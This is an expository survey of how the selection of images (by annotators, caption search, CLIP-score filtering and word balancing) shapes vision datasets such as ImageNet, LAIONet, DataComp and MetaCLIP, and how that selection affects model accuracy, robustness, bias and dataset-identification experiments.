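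The result, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some classes are far larger than others, so the researchers averaged accuracy over classes to give each class equal weight, as it has in ImageNet. Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet, and most of the highly accurate models lost at least 10 points. When the researchers instead weighted classes by their frequency in LAIONet, accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points.

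The drop doesn't depend on using CLIP to compare texts. When Shirali and Hardt replaced CLIP with the text encoder MPNet, models lost 10 to 15 points. They also made a smaller set from the 50 best-matching captions in each class, and the models that did well on ImageNet lost 7 to 10 points on that set.

LAIONet's pictures might be harder, or more of its labels might be wrong. To check, the researchers had CLIP classify both datasets by comparing each picture with the class names and definitions. Its accuracy differed by only about two points, so they concluded that LAIONet is not harder, at least for CLIP. They advise caution because CLIP's text encoder, which they had used to choose the captions, was trained together with its image encoder. LAION's makers had also used CLIP to discard pictures that did not match their captions, which probably raises its accuracy on LAIONet further.

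The similarity between CLIP's training data and LAIONet may also explain CLIP's steady score. CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the web, and LAIONet consists of web pictures whose captions name the class. The networks trained on ImageNet learned from pictures that annotators had approved. On the conditional-probability reading, each model should do best on data collected in a similar way to its training data. The comparison fits that reading, but it also fits the simpler idea that CLIP had seen more varied pictures and learned to recognise objects better.

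### How a caption limits selection

Shirali and Hardt attribute the drop to the greater variety of LAIONet's pictures within a class. They define *intra-class similarity* as the similarity between the CLIP image embeddings of two pictures from the same class. It was significantly lower in LAIONet than in ImageNet in almost two thirds of the classes. Models also did worse in classes where LAIONet was much more varied than ImageNet.

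They explain the difference with two causal graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows show what influences what. In both graphs, the class influences the picture and the text that goes with it, and the picture and the text may also be linked. The graphs differ in what influences selection:

- **LAIONet:** text → selection.
- **ImageNet:** text → selection and picture → selection.

In LAIONet, two pictures with the same caption have the same chance of getting in, whatever they look like. Among pictures x with a given text t, selection therefore changes nothing:

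p(x | t, selected) = p(x | t).

Suppose 100 photographs have the caption "my favourite mug". The mug is in plain view in 70 of them, and a laptop half hides it in the other 30. A program that reads only captions keeps all 100 or none, so if it keeps them, 30% still show a half-hidden mug. If annotators look at the pictures and accept 90% of the plain views but 30% of the half-hidden ones, they keep 63 plain views and 9 half-hidden mugs. The share of half-hidden mugs drops to 12.5%, although every picture is correctly labelled.

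Shirali and Hardt call the caption an *information bottleneck*, because selection can depend on a picture only through the information in its caption. This limits the distortion but does not rule it out, since selection still determines which captions are included. Shirali and Hardt did not search for visual descriptions, so they hope that the choice of captions within a class has little to do with how the pictures look. This may not always hold, since a caption that spells out "coffee mug" may come from a shop, and shops tend to photograph mugs in plain view.

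The graph for LAIONet also leaves out an earlier selection step. Before anyone searched the captions, LAION's makers had used CLIP to decide which pairs of picture and caption to keep, and that decision did depend on the picture. LAIONet therefore shows what happens when the picture has less influence on selection, but still some.

Selecting clear pictures can harm a classifier even when the selection doesn't change the probability of each label given the pixels. As in Zadrozny's analysis of sample selection, estimates become less precise where few examples remain. If few pictures of half-hidden mugs remain, for example, a network has little data from which to learn to recognise them.

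### Evidence that the pictures mattered

Nobody recorded exactly how each picture got into ImageNet, so Shirali and Hardt looked for indirect evidence that the pictures had influenced selection. Four experiments suggest this influence, some more convincingly than others.

They began with the three versions of ImageNetV2. The pictures were less varied in versions that required stricter approval from annotators. The matched version, with the lowest selection frequency, was about as varied as LAIONet, and most models lost a similar amount of accuracy on both. The version with the highest selection frequencies was the most like ImageNet in variety. If matching had worked perfectly, the matched version would have been the most like ImageNet, so this result agrees with the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found.

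The second experiment used ImageNet-Captions, which restores the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for about a third of ImageNet's pictures. If text alone had determined selection, these texts should clearly indicate the class. Most did, but a sizeable minority were not close to the class's name and definition. In those cases, on average at least 5% of the other classes fitted the text better than the assigned class did. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the restored text may be incomplete, as the researchers acknowledge. ImageNet's makers also searched in four other languages, and an English definition may match a Dutch title poorly even when both describe the same bird.

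In the third experiment, the researchers matched each of these Flickr texts to the LAION picture with the most similar caption, keeping only close matches. If the picture had played no part in ImageNet's selection, pictures with nearly the same text should be about equally varied in both collections. The LAION pictures were significantly more varied in almost 70% of the classes. But the researchers found no good match for many texts, and they suggest repeating the test with the larger LAION-5B.

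The comparison also assumes that a given text accompanies the same kinds of picture on Flickr as on the rest of the web. Ramos and colleagues showed that CLIP's embeddings depend partly on cameras and compression, so the embeddings of pictures from many websites may vary more for reasons unrelated to the pictures' content. This problem also affects the original comparison of LAIONet with ImageNet, but it affects the ImageNetV2 experiment much less because all three versions came from Flickr.

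The fourth experiment, which the researchers added in the published version, uses only LAION, so the source stays the same. They built four datasets of about the same size as LAIONet, selecting pictures by how similar both the caption and the picture were to the class. From one dataset to the next, they relaxed the caption requirement and tightened the picture requirement. The pictures became steadily less varied, and eventually less varied than ImageNet's. The result was even clearer when they measured variety with other image encoders.

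This experiment is the best evidence that looking at pictures during selection makes a dataset less varied, because the researchers changed the selection rule themselves. It does not show how large the effect was in ImageNet, since CLIP may favour different pictures than annotators do. The search engines may also have used visual features to rank results, so the annotators may not have been the only cause.

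Shirali and Hardt advise people who want a varied dataset to select pictures based on a short text rather than by looking at them. But someone who doesn't look at a picture can't tell when its caption names something outside the frame, a drawback their study does not measure.

### New classes and no annotators

ImageNetV2 and LAIONet both test networks trained on ImageNet. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether the network designs that succeeded on ImageNet would also have succeeded if researchers had spent the 2010s competing on a very different dataset.

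ImageNot has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, all taken from LAION-5B. The classes are WordNet nouns that ImageNet does not use, such as "cleats" and "batter". The researchers chose pictures by using RoBERTa, a language model trained only on text, to compare captions with WordNet's definitions. Nobody checked the labels, and many are presumably wrong.

They then trained nine network designs from scratch on ImageNot and tested them on ImageNot pictures kept out of training. The designs ranged from AlexNet, which won the 2012 competition, to much more recent convolutional networks and transformers. Because they already knew the ranking on ImageNet, they could have kept adjusting a model that did worse than expected until it took its expected place. To prevent this, they gave every design the same number of tuning runs, fixed in advance, and widened the range of settings only if some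 model failed to train.

The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, and their relative gains were nearly the same. EfficientNet V2, the best of the nine, reached 85% accuracy on ImageNet, 1.49 times AlexNet's 57%. On ImageNot it reached about 60%, 1.5 times AlexNet's score of about 40%. Across all nine designs, a straight line relating the two sets of relative gains had a slope of 1.01, with a correlation of 0.99.

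Accuracy was far lower on ImageNot than on ImageNet, but this isn't comparable to the drop on ImageNetV2, because the networks tested on ImageNot were also trained on it. They had different classes to learn, and wrong labels in the test set lower the score of even a perfect classifier.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores can establish, groups ImageNot with ImageNetV2 and LAIONet as cases in which scores fell sharply while rankings stayed stable. This stability matters most for large differences between designs. For ImageNot, Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that marked notable advances, several of them years apart. When they trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, many of the best scored too close together to rank reliably. They also cite Kornblith and colleagues, who found that rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller, older datasets. A one-point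 lead on ImageNet is therefore a poor reason to expect one design to beat another on a different dataset.

A stable ranking also doesn't show that the winning networks recognise objects. ImageNot's ranking would be the same whether better designs were better at recognising objects or better at estimating the probability of a label under whatever pipeline supplied the data.

What the networks learned did depend on the dataset. When Salaudeen and Hardt froze the encoders and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-10, the encoders trained on ImageNet did notably better than those trained on ImageNot. They attribute this to ImageNot's noisy labels. The choice of classes may also have contributed, since six of CIFAR-10's ten classes are animals, and ImageNot leaves out the many animals in ImageNet.

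## Filtering web images with an earlier model

LAION used an existing CLIP model to decide which pictures to keep in its datasets, and many developers of contrastive vision-language models now choose training data this way. Nobody looks at the individual pictures, and what the earlier model learned from its own data influences which pictures the next model trains on.

### Alt text in place of labels

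The captions come from *alt text*, a description that a web page's author can attach to an image. Screen readers read it aloud, and browsers show it when the image fails to load. Many authors omit it or write it carelessly. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text and 10.9% of the existing alt texts were uninformative, such as "blank". Other authors write alt text mainly for search engines. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) gives "click to enlarge" and "Certified pre-owned 2018" as examples from its own data.

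OpenAI built CLIP's training set with word searches, somewhat as ImageNet's makers had. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the company looked for image-text pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries, took up to 20,000 pairs per query, and collected about 400 million in total. OpenAI released the model but not the data.

LAION, a non-profit organisation, built a public substitute from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Its researchers collected image links with their alt text and kept the pairs that OpenAI's model scored highly. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that this left 5.85 billion of about 50 billion pairs, including 2.32 billion in English. LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023 after a researcher found links to images of child sexual abuse in it. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption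 19M)* (2025) describes the replacement, which omits 2,236 links and has about 5.5 billion pairs.

### The CLIP score

The filter turns the picture into an embedding v and the text into an embedding w, then computes their cosine similarity:

score = v · w / (|v| |w|).

The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If v = (1, 2, 2) and w = (−3, 4, 0), then v · w is −3 + 8 + 0 = 5, the lengths are 3 and 5, and the score is 5/15 ≈ 0.33. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter keeps this pair. If the text's embedding were (−4, 0, 3) instead, the score would be 2/15 ≈ 0.13 and the filter would drop the pair.

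Hong and colleagues give LAION's threshold as 0.3 for its first collection, LAION-400M, and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. *T-MARS* (2023) gives 0.281 for LAION-400M. With the CLIP model that LAION used, a threshold of 0.281 would remove about 70% of the web pairs in one large sample.

Suppose the web has 100 nearly identical photographs of a white enamel mug, with the following alt texts and invented scores.

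| Alt text | Photographs | Score | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.28 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White enamel mug on a table | 20 | 0.33 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Mug | 25 | 0.29 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Taza esmaltada blanca | 15 | 0.25 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Camping gift for dad | 20 | 0.21 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| IMG_2041 | 20 | 0.13 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

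At a threshold of 0.20, the filter removes only the file names. At 0.28, it also removes a correct description in Spanish, and the share of texts that contain "mug" rises from 45% to 100%. At 0.30, it removes a quarter of the photographs because their correct English caption is too short to score well.

In the selection formula, s(x, y) is now 1 for pairs above the threshold and 0 for the rest, with the alt text as y. Because s depends on the picture and the text together, it does not cancel. Uchiyama and colleagues' result shows that, for a given picture, the score rises with p(text | image) / p(text), as estimated from the web pages that CLIP learned from. A text therefore passes if it was much more likely with such a picture in the old data than it was overall. The next model then estimates the probability of a caption in data selected using the old model's estimates.

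A pair can also score well because the caption's words appear in the image, as on a poster. *T-MARS* masks any text in the image before scoring, so the score reflects the rest of the image.

### Changing only the filter

In most comparisons of datasets, the source of the pictures, the size of the collection and the training method all differ. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) kept everything the same except the filter. They took image links and alt text from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022, downloaded about 16.8 billion pairs, removed sexual or offensive material and near-copies of test pictures, and drew a random pool of 12.8 billion pairs from what was left. Each entrant in the benchmark chooses a subset of this pool. The same program then trains a CLIP model on each subset and tests it on 38 tasks.

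Training always uses 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats, so a subset half the size of the pool goes through the network twice. Three smaller versions reduce both the pool and the amount of training. The table shows results for the full pool. The models were not trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average score, 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% |
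| LAION's rule (English text, score above 0.28) | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| Highest 30% of CLIP scores | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| Highest 30%, and picture similar to ImageNet's | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% |

The best filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points while discarding almost nine tenths of the pool. OpenAI's model of the same size, trained with the same computation, scores 75.5%. With a tenth of the data and less training, the same filter raised accuracy even more, from 45.9% to 63.1%. Random subsets never beat the full pool, so repeating fewer pictures more often does not explain the gain.

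The higher ImageNet score in the last row is partly a result of the filter's design. Gadre and colleagues sorted the pool's pictures into 100,000 groups by CLIP embedding and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training pictures, so the collection leans towards the sort of picture that ImageNet's annotators approved. The average over all 38 tasks also rose by 4.2 points, which suggests a broader benefit, although several of those tasks use variants of ImageNet. Filtering by CLIP score alone, which doesn't use ImageNet's pictures, still added 4.1 points on ImageNet and 2.9 on average.

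### Does a better classifier make a better filter?

Filtering seems to involve more than spotting wrong captions, because more accurate CLIP models do not reliably do it better. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) filtered a DataComp pool of 128 million image-text pairs with many different CLIP models and trained a new model on each result. The filters' ImageNet accuracy did not correlate with that of the models trained on their selections. One filter had an ImageNet accuracy 30% lower than that of OpenAI's models but selected equally good training data.

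The quality of the filter's own training data mattered much more. The team began with 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a cleaner web collection, and replaced a growing share of them with unfiltered pairs. The filters' accuracy as classifiers declined steadily, but even a small share of unfiltered pairs was enough to make the data they selected only slightly better than unfiltered data.

The term Z in Uchiyama and colleagues' formula may be part of the reason. It cancels when a CLIP model compares class names for one picture, but not when a filter applies one threshold to scores from different pictures. A model could therefore rank class names well for each picture and still give some kinds of picture higher scores than others. Fang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

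Data Filtering Networks built its best filter by training a small CLIP model on 357 million image-text pairs with human-verified captions, then training it further on ImageNet and two captioned collections. The filter was used to select the top 15% of DataComp's full pool. A model trained on the selected data scored 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points above DataComp's best model, but its average across all evaluation tasks was only 0.6 points higher. The filter's extra training seems to have made it favour data that helps on ImageNet. In a test with a tenth of the data, the extra training raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8% but the average only from 55.0% to 56.0%.

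Tuning the filter to ImageNet worked better than adding ImageNet's pictures to the new model's training data. Adding the pictures improved accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but not on sketches and other unusual renderings, whereas tuning the filter improved accuracy on all of them. A filter trained on three public collections also selected slightly better data than OpenAI's model, which was trained on private data.

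### Who and what the filter removes

Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's CLIP filter to 12.8 million of DataComp's image-text pairs, kept the top 30%, and compared how often different kinds of pairs passed. The dataset has no information about the people in it, so they estimated this information from several signals, including words in the alt text and the website's country code.

The pass rate depended heavily on language. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% of the texts were in English, and 48% of those passed. The overall pass rate was 30%, so only about 20% of the other texts can have passed, and filtering must have raised the English share to about 57%. The languages with the next-highest pass rates were mostly Western European. OpenAI had trained its model on English text, so this is expected, but LAION also used CLIP filtering for its multilingual data. Websites with non-Western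 country codes also had lower pass rates. Among English texts, the gap between Western and other countries was smaller and did not always appear.

Texts that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter much less often than texts with other identity words. The team also ran Amazon's face-analysis software on about 11,000 photographs with a single face. The software classified 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Photographs of women over 20 passed less often than those of men over 20, while photographs of girls passed more often than those of boys.

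Hong and colleagues call this pattern *exclusion amplification*, because the filter removed a larger share of groups that were already rare. It fits their results for language, gender and age better than those for race. They estimated race by comparing each face's CLIP embedding with those of people who had reported their race. Faces closest to Asian people's passed the filter least often, but the next lowest rate was for faces closest to white people's, which made up two thirds of the sample. Faces closest to Black people's passed most often.

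The audit shows which pairs the filter removed, but it can't fully explain why. A group may appear mostly on websites with poor alt text, so any good filter would drop many pictures of that group. The software also makes mistakes about gender and age. Whatever the reason for the removals, the next model is trained without those pictures.

Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 points above the next category. These sites rely on descriptions to sell their pictures, so they have good reason to write accurate ones. A filter that selects pictures that closely match their text will therefore favour professional photographs of easily named things over pictures like a family snapshot with a joke for a caption.

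### English-only collections

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, measured how filtering training data by language affects the finished model. They used WebLI, Google's private collection, which holds 10 billion pictures with text in over 100 languages according to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025). They trained SigLIP models on only the English image-text pairs, on all pairs, or on all pairs with the text machine-translated into English. Each run processed 10 billion examples, and they trained each kind of model three times to measure chance variation.

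| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Dollar Street (household objects in 63 countries) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GLDv2 (landmarks in 84 countries) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| GeoDE (everyday objects in six world regions) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |

The English-only model won on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries, and lost on the other three tests. It labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. Translation affects the comparison because the class names in these tests are in English. On household objects, the untranslated collection's lead of 0.3 points was within chance variation, so the translated collection provides the clearest evidence that the pictures themselves matter.

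Dollar Street also records each household's income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of the objects in homes with the lowest incomes and 62.4% in those with the highest, a gap of 32.5 points. With all the pictures and translated text, the gap was 27.4 points, so the filter accounts for about five points of it. The rest may arise partly because some objects in poorer homes are harder to recognise or match ImageNet's class names less well.

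A linear probe tested the image encoders without class names by predicting the country where each GeoDE photograph was taken. With up to 25 training pictures per country, it was correct 23.2% of the time on the English-only encoder and 36.5% on the translated one. The filter had changed what the encoder learned to distinguish, as well as the model's vocabulary.

The trade-off is less severe than it appears in the table. Pouget and colleagues also trained a model that drew five examples from the English set for every one from the translated set. It scored almost the same as the English-only model on ImageNet (70.3%) and 2.6 points higher on landmarks (46.4%). Training on all the pairs first and finishing with the English ones had a similar effect, but starting with the English pairs and finishing with the rest gave a worse combination of scores.

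### What made CLIP robust

OpenAI emphasized the *robustness* of CLIP, which lost less accuracy than ImageNet-trained models when the test images changed. Recht and colleagues fitted a line relating ImageNet-trained models' accuracy on ImageNet to their accuracy on ImageNetV2. By that line, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet should score about 63% on ImageNetV2. CLIP models lose only about six points, so a CLIP model with the same ImageNet score would reach 69%. The six-point difference between 69% and 63% is its *effective robustness*, or accuracy beyond what its ImageNet score predicts.

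CLIP differed from earlier models in its data, its use of language and its loss, and any of these might have made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They trained two sets of models on the pictures in ImageNet-Captions, one to match each picture with its original Flickr text and the other to predict its ImageNet label. The two sets had about the same effective robustness on most tests, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

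Next they took 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They trained an encoder on the pictures without their captions. To turn it into a classifier, they used the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions, and the two had similar effective robustness.

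In further tests, changing the phrases used for the classes did not explain the robustness, and neither did training on ImageNet with contrastive losses that compare pictures with each other. Earlier work had already shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but does not change effective robustness. That leaves the choice of pictures as the main cause. The models trained on ImageNet-Captions were weak (the best caption-trained one scored 31.5% on ImageNet), so the result might not hold for much larger models. The Flickr classifier also depended on text for its labels. But the two experiments agree, and they fit the conditional-probability reading, because changing the pipeline mattered more than changing the training method. Captions helped indirectly, by letting people collect varied pictures without labelling them.

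Adding more sources may not always help. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six web sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, LAION and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, but no source was best on every test. On ImageNetV2, models trained on each source had nearly the same effective robustness.

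When Nguyen and colleagues mixed 7.5 million pairs each from Flickr and LAION, the models' effective robustness fell between that of models trained on either source alone. Using all 30 million pairs did not change this. They showed in a simplified mathematical model that mixing dilutes the robustness of the better source, and suggest that filtering with CLIP works by undoing some of this dilution in Common Crawl. In DataComp, however, adding four outside collections to CLIP-filtered data from a pool of 1.28 billion pairs raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points. The two results are compatible because effective robustness measures only how far accuracy on other test sets exceeds what the ImageNet score predicts.

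### Balancing words or clusters instead

MetaCLIP, published by Xu and colleagues at Meta in 2023, avoids using an earlier model. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, describe its steps:

1. Make a list of 500,000 entries from WordNet and the English Wikipedia's words, word pairs and page titles.
2. Find every entry that occurs in each alt text, and count how many texts match each entry.
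3. Keep every pair that matches a rare entry, meaning one with fewer than t matches. For a common entry, keep each matching pair with probability t / matches.

MetaCLIP used t = 170,000 to collect 2.5 billion image-text pairs. If 1.7 million texts contained "mug" and 4,000 contained "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet), it would keep a tenth of the "mug" pairs and all the "pickelhaube" pairs. As in LAIONet, selection at this stage depends only on the text.

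Balancing changes how likely each word is for a given picture. Suppose web authors are equally likely to call a certain vessel "mug" or "stein", and "stein" is rare enough overall that balancing keeps every match. Out of 200 such pictures, the dataset keeps 10 labelled "mug" and 100 labelled "stein", so the best estimate for "stein" rises from 50% to 91%. The list of entries also acts as a filter, because the dataset excludes any text that matches none of them.

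Chuang and colleagues object that filtering with CLIP, or with a data filtering network, copies an existing model and hands control of the data to whoever trained it. *Data Filtering Networks* argues that this isn't copying, since the new models outperform the filter. Both can be right, because a new model can be more accurate than its filter even though it wasn't trained on the pictures that the filter scored too low. *Data Filtering Networks* also reports higher ImageNet accuracy for a model trained on its largest collection (83.4%) than for a MetaCLIP model of the same design (80.5%), though the two differed in more than their data.

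Developers of self-supervised encoders can select images without using text. *DINOv2 Meets Text* describes a method that groups images into clusters and draws from each, so that very common kinds do not dominate. This needs no list of concepts, but which images count as similar depends on the embeddings used for clustering. Some self-supervised training still relies on text to select images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained its encoders on two billion MetaCLIP images, which had been chosen by their alt text.

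### Multilingual collections in 2025 and 2026

A larger collection might make up for what a filter removes. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) gathered 100 billion image-text pairs and removed only harmful images and personal information. With the same amount of training, using 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion lowered the best model's ImageNet error only from 25.6% to 24.9%, and results across the standard tests did not improve significantly. But a mid-sized model, given ten examples per place, became better at identifying where Dollar Street photographs were taken, with accuracy rising from 35.9% to 41.7%. A model sees rare subjects often enough to learn them only when the collection is very large.

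Wang and colleagues then used a CLIP model to reduce the data to five billion pairs. Models trained on the filtered data did worse on the tests of cultural diversity, even at the largest scale. The filtered set was English-only, so these losses combine the effects of language and CLIP score. Hong and colleagues' audit suggests that the two are hard to separate in practice, since the score favours English. In Pouget and colleagues' study, however, a quality filter trained on worldwide data removed about 60% of the pairs without erasing the advantage of the translated collection. The loss therefore depends on what the filter has learned as well as how much it discards.

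MetaCLIP 2 extends the balancing method to more than 300 languages. Each language has its own list of entries and its own threshold, set so that rare entries supply 6% of the matches, as they do in English. The collection has about five billion pairs, two billion of them in English, according to the *MetaCLIP 2* slides. Earlier multilingual models had usually done worse on English tests, and SigLIP 2's training data was kept 90% English. With MetaCLIP 2, models up to the size of OpenAI's largest still lost English accuracy. A larger model, trained for longer to match the extra data, rose from 80.5% to 81.3% on ImageNet, so at that size dropping other languages no longer improves accuracy even on that test.

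Filtering with an earlier model is still common. The method in *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) first discards the 30% of image-caption pairs with the lowest CLIP scores, then ranks the rest by how much swapping a phrase in the caption changes the score. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* still lists keeping captions in one target language as a typical step.

Even multilingual models do worse on languages with little text on the web. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) tries to improve MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP 2 on these languages by retraining the first few layers of their text encoders. It leaves the image encoders unchanged, so the models can learn new words for things they already distinguish, but the retraining can't restore images that an earlier filter removed.

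## Guessing which dataset an image came from

A dataset filtered with CLIP should look different from a dataset of Flickr uploads, even if both contain millions of varied images. Researchers test this by training a classifier to predict which dataset an image came from instead of what object it shows.

### Twelve datasets in 2011

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 datasets, including ImageNet and Tiny Images. They described each picture with hand-designed measurements, such as a tally of local edge directions, and fitted a linear classifier to predict which dataset it came from. The best version was right for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for random guessing.

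Some of these datasets had different purposes, such as collecting whole scenes or single objects, so Torralba and Efros repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101, an older collection of single objects, mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars. In LabelMe, a collection of street and indoor scenes, other objects often hid part of the car.

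To test how well object classifiers transfer between datasets, they also trained a classifier on each of six datasets to find pictures that contain a car, then tested each one on all six. The scores below are average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks pictures with cars above the rest. A random ranking would score about 5 out of 100.

| Test pictures | Trained on the same dataset | Average when trained on the others |
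|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 34.1 |

Each row uses the same test pictures, so differences in difficulty between the test sets cannot explain the drops. On average, the score fell from 53.4 to 27.5. There were exceptions. For example, on PASCAL's pictures, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 36.0, slightly more than the one trained on PASCAL.

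Torralba and Efros suggest four causes: which pictures people collect, how photographers frame objects, how each dataset defines its categories, and which pictures it includes as examples of "not a car". The transfer test doesn't separate their effects. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues later tried to reduce the problem by giving a classifier one set of weights shared by all datasets and another set for each dataset, which could capture what was peculiar to that dataset.

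### Three web collections

By the 2020s, datasets were far larger, and their creators had tried to make them more varied. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing test with three of them: YFCC (100 million Flickr pictures), Conceptual 12M (from web pages) and DataComp's filtered collection. They trained a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on a million pictures from each. It identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. A version with only 7,000 adjustable numbers, instead of 27 million, scored 72.4%.

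Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4% accuracy, and only two scored above 50%, even though they could browse the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked.

Liu and He also tried every combination of three datasets from a list of six. Accuracy was lowest, at 62.8%, for CC, DataComp and LAION. The network often confused DataComp with LAION, probably because both consist of images from Common Crawl filtered with CLIP.

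A network can score well on its training pictures by memorising them, so Liu and He ran a control. They drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC, which differed only by chance. With up to 10,000 pictures in each and no augmentation, a network learned the source of every training picture but scored about 33% on new ones, no better than guessing. With 100,000 pictures in each, it could not learn the sources of even the training pictures.

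For the real datasets, accuracy on new pictures rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training pictures per dataset to 80.1% with 100,000 and 84.7% with a million. The datasets must therefore differ in ways that recur from picture to picture. The control doesn't show what those differences are. They could be in what the pictures contain, such as beaches, or in how the files were processed.

Liu and He tested whether the network relied on such settings by degrading all the training and test pictures. Accuracy was still 80.2% with strong colour changes, 78.1% with heavy blur and 75.1% with heavy noise. Shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels gave 78.4%, and 32 by 32 gave 68.4%. They concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces.

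They also froze encoders trained to name datasets and fitted linear probes to classify ImageNet's 1,000 object classes. Accuracy was 27.7% with the encoder trained on the three collections, 34.8% with one trained on all six, and 6.7% with an encoder that had random weights. Learning to name datasets had therefore taught the encoders something useful for recognising objects. MoCo v3, a self-supervised encoder, scored 76.7%, so what they learned may have been fairly basic, such as how to detect edges and textures.

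### Isolating content, structure and colour

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed most of the information from the pictures in the same three collections and trained a new network on what was left. Chance is again 33.3%. Their network scored 82.0% on the original pictures, lower than Liu and He's, because they trained it for less time.

| What the network received | Accuracy |
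|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high-pass filter) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Broad light and dark areas only (low-pass filter) | 70.4% |
| Map of object and surface types | 69.8% |
| One-sentence description | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

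The clues overlap, so these figures cannot be added together to break down the 82%. In one run, outlines gave 73.1% and labelled boxes gave 61.5%, but combining them still gave 73.1%.

The descriptions are the best evidence that the collections differ in content. A vision-language model wrote them, and text contains no pixels from which to detect compression or resizing. The model might describe blurry pictures differently, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such models have their own biases. But they also used the same image generator to make new pictures from all three collections' descriptions, and trained a network on those pictures. That network scored 58.1%, although the processing of the original files could not directly affect the new pictures.

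YFCC has more outdoor scenes and more people doing things together than the other two datasets, as one would expect from Flickr, and its pictures are darker. DataComp has many products on plain backgrounds and the fewest kinds of object per picture. CC lies between them. A logistic regression given only which ImageNet objects another model had detected in a picture guessed the dataset correctly for 52.0% of pictures.

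### The size of the original file

*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) challenged the idea that high accuracy reflects differences in content. It found that the datasets have different distributions of image resolution, defined as the average of an image's width and height in pixels. Most of the images at about 100 pixels came from DataComp, while CC was the most common source at about 640.

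A classifier receives every picture at the same size, usually 224 by 224 pixels, so Liu and He had argued that it could not use resolution directly. It can still use resolution indirectly, because resizing leaves traces. Enlarging a 100-pixel picture to 224 pixels makes it blurry, since the program has to estimate most of the pixels. Shrinking a 640-pixel picture merges several pixels into one and keeps edges sharp.

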